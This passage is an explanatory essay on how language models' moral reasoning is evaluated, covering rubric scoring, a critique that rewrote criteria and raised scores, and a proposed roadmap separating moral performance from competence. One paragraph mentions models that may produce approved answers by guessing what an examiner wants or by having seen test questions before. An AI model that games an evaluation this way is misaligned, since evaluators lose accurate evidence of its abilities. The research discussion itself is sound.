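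The researchers checked that the criteria didn't favour one side. For 30 of the dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a good argument for one action, and another group wrote a good argument for the alternative. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, which is not a significant difference. Scoring arguments is an advance on marking verdicts, because a tester can use hard cases without first solving them. But a high score doesn't show that a verdict is right, since two advisers who argue equally well for and against assisted dying will both get high marks even though at least one of them is wrong.

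The leading models of 2025 satisfied about 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those on logical reasoning, which involves weighing considerations against each other. (The text of the paper gives lower averages, 77.5 and 41.5 per cent, but the scores it lists for individual models average out to the higher figures.) One would expect this gap if recognising obvious wrongs is easier than deciding between serious duties. The models' scores were also almost unrelated to their results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning, so a hospital can't infer that a model will be good at ethics because it is good at mathematics.

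Zhu and Lazar think these results make the models look worse than they are. The experts wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote free-form analyses, and Zhu and Lazar object that no humans were scored on the models' task. When they asked three leading models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, the models' lists covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the experts had included. They also argue that many of the experts' criteria broke the project's own rule that a criterion should be general enough for most good responses to meet. After they used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 44 per cent of the criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the changes, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

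A score of 70 is hard to interpret without a human comparison. The experts' arguments on 30 of the dilemmas provide only a rough one, because they were few and only about 500 words each. A problem with Zhu and Lazar's revision is that language models rewrote the criteria for marking language models, after the original scores were known. The revised test also separates models less well, since the gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while the far more powerful GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Small models may be that good at moral reasoning, or the revised criteria may, like the fixed points, be so easy that nearly every model meets them. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results concern neatly described dilemmas and don't show whether a model gives its answers for the right sort of reasons.

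### Competence in unfamiliar cases

Julia Haas and ten co-authors address that last question in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they distinguish moral *performance*, producing appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, producing them based on morally relevant considerations. A candidate who says that mocking the trainee is wrong only because the trainee might sue has performed well without showing much competence.

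The paper proposes ways to test for competence but doesn't show that any model has or lacks it. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, so they have probably already encountered the standard moral test questions and people's comments on them. Haas and her co-authors therefore want new questions designed to catch a model that is guessing what the examiner wants to hear. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. As with a candidate who fakes the answers, a model's right answers may not show competence, but the model needn't intend to deceive. It only has to repeat what people usually say about torture.

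The authors also recommend asking each question in different formats. In one case they describe, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. The authors also recommend varying both morally relevant and irrelevant facts. A model should usually change its verdict on a lie to one's spouse if the lie is part of planning a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. The hospital could test its adviser this way by changing whether a patient has repeatedly asked to die, and then changing only the patient's name.

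Joshua May, one of the co-authors, doesn't think current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Lazar is more optimistic. He believes the best models can already reason well about individual cases, at least on paper, and that the harder problem is whether their judgments about different cases fit together. Much of the evidence for his view comes from his own laboratory, so it would be useful for others to repeat the experiments.

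His laboratory has also tested how consistent models' judgments are with one another. The researchers took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, with each version describing a better outcome than the last. They repeatedly asked models to choose between these versions and unrelated statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose a statement more often as the outcome improves. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent on this measure, compared with 10 per cent for a model not yet trained to be an assistant.

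Models seemed more coherent about subjects close to those their makers had covered in that later training. Lazar suggests that the training may give a model a stable character that doesn't extend far beyond familiar subjects, though he hasn't yet tested this. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a similar finding from an earlier study, in which older models' agreement with abstract moral principles barely predicted their judgments about concrete cases. If current models have the same weakness, their answers about fixed points will be especially poor evidence of how they judge unusual cases, because few moral subjects are more familiar than the wrongness of torturing people for fun.
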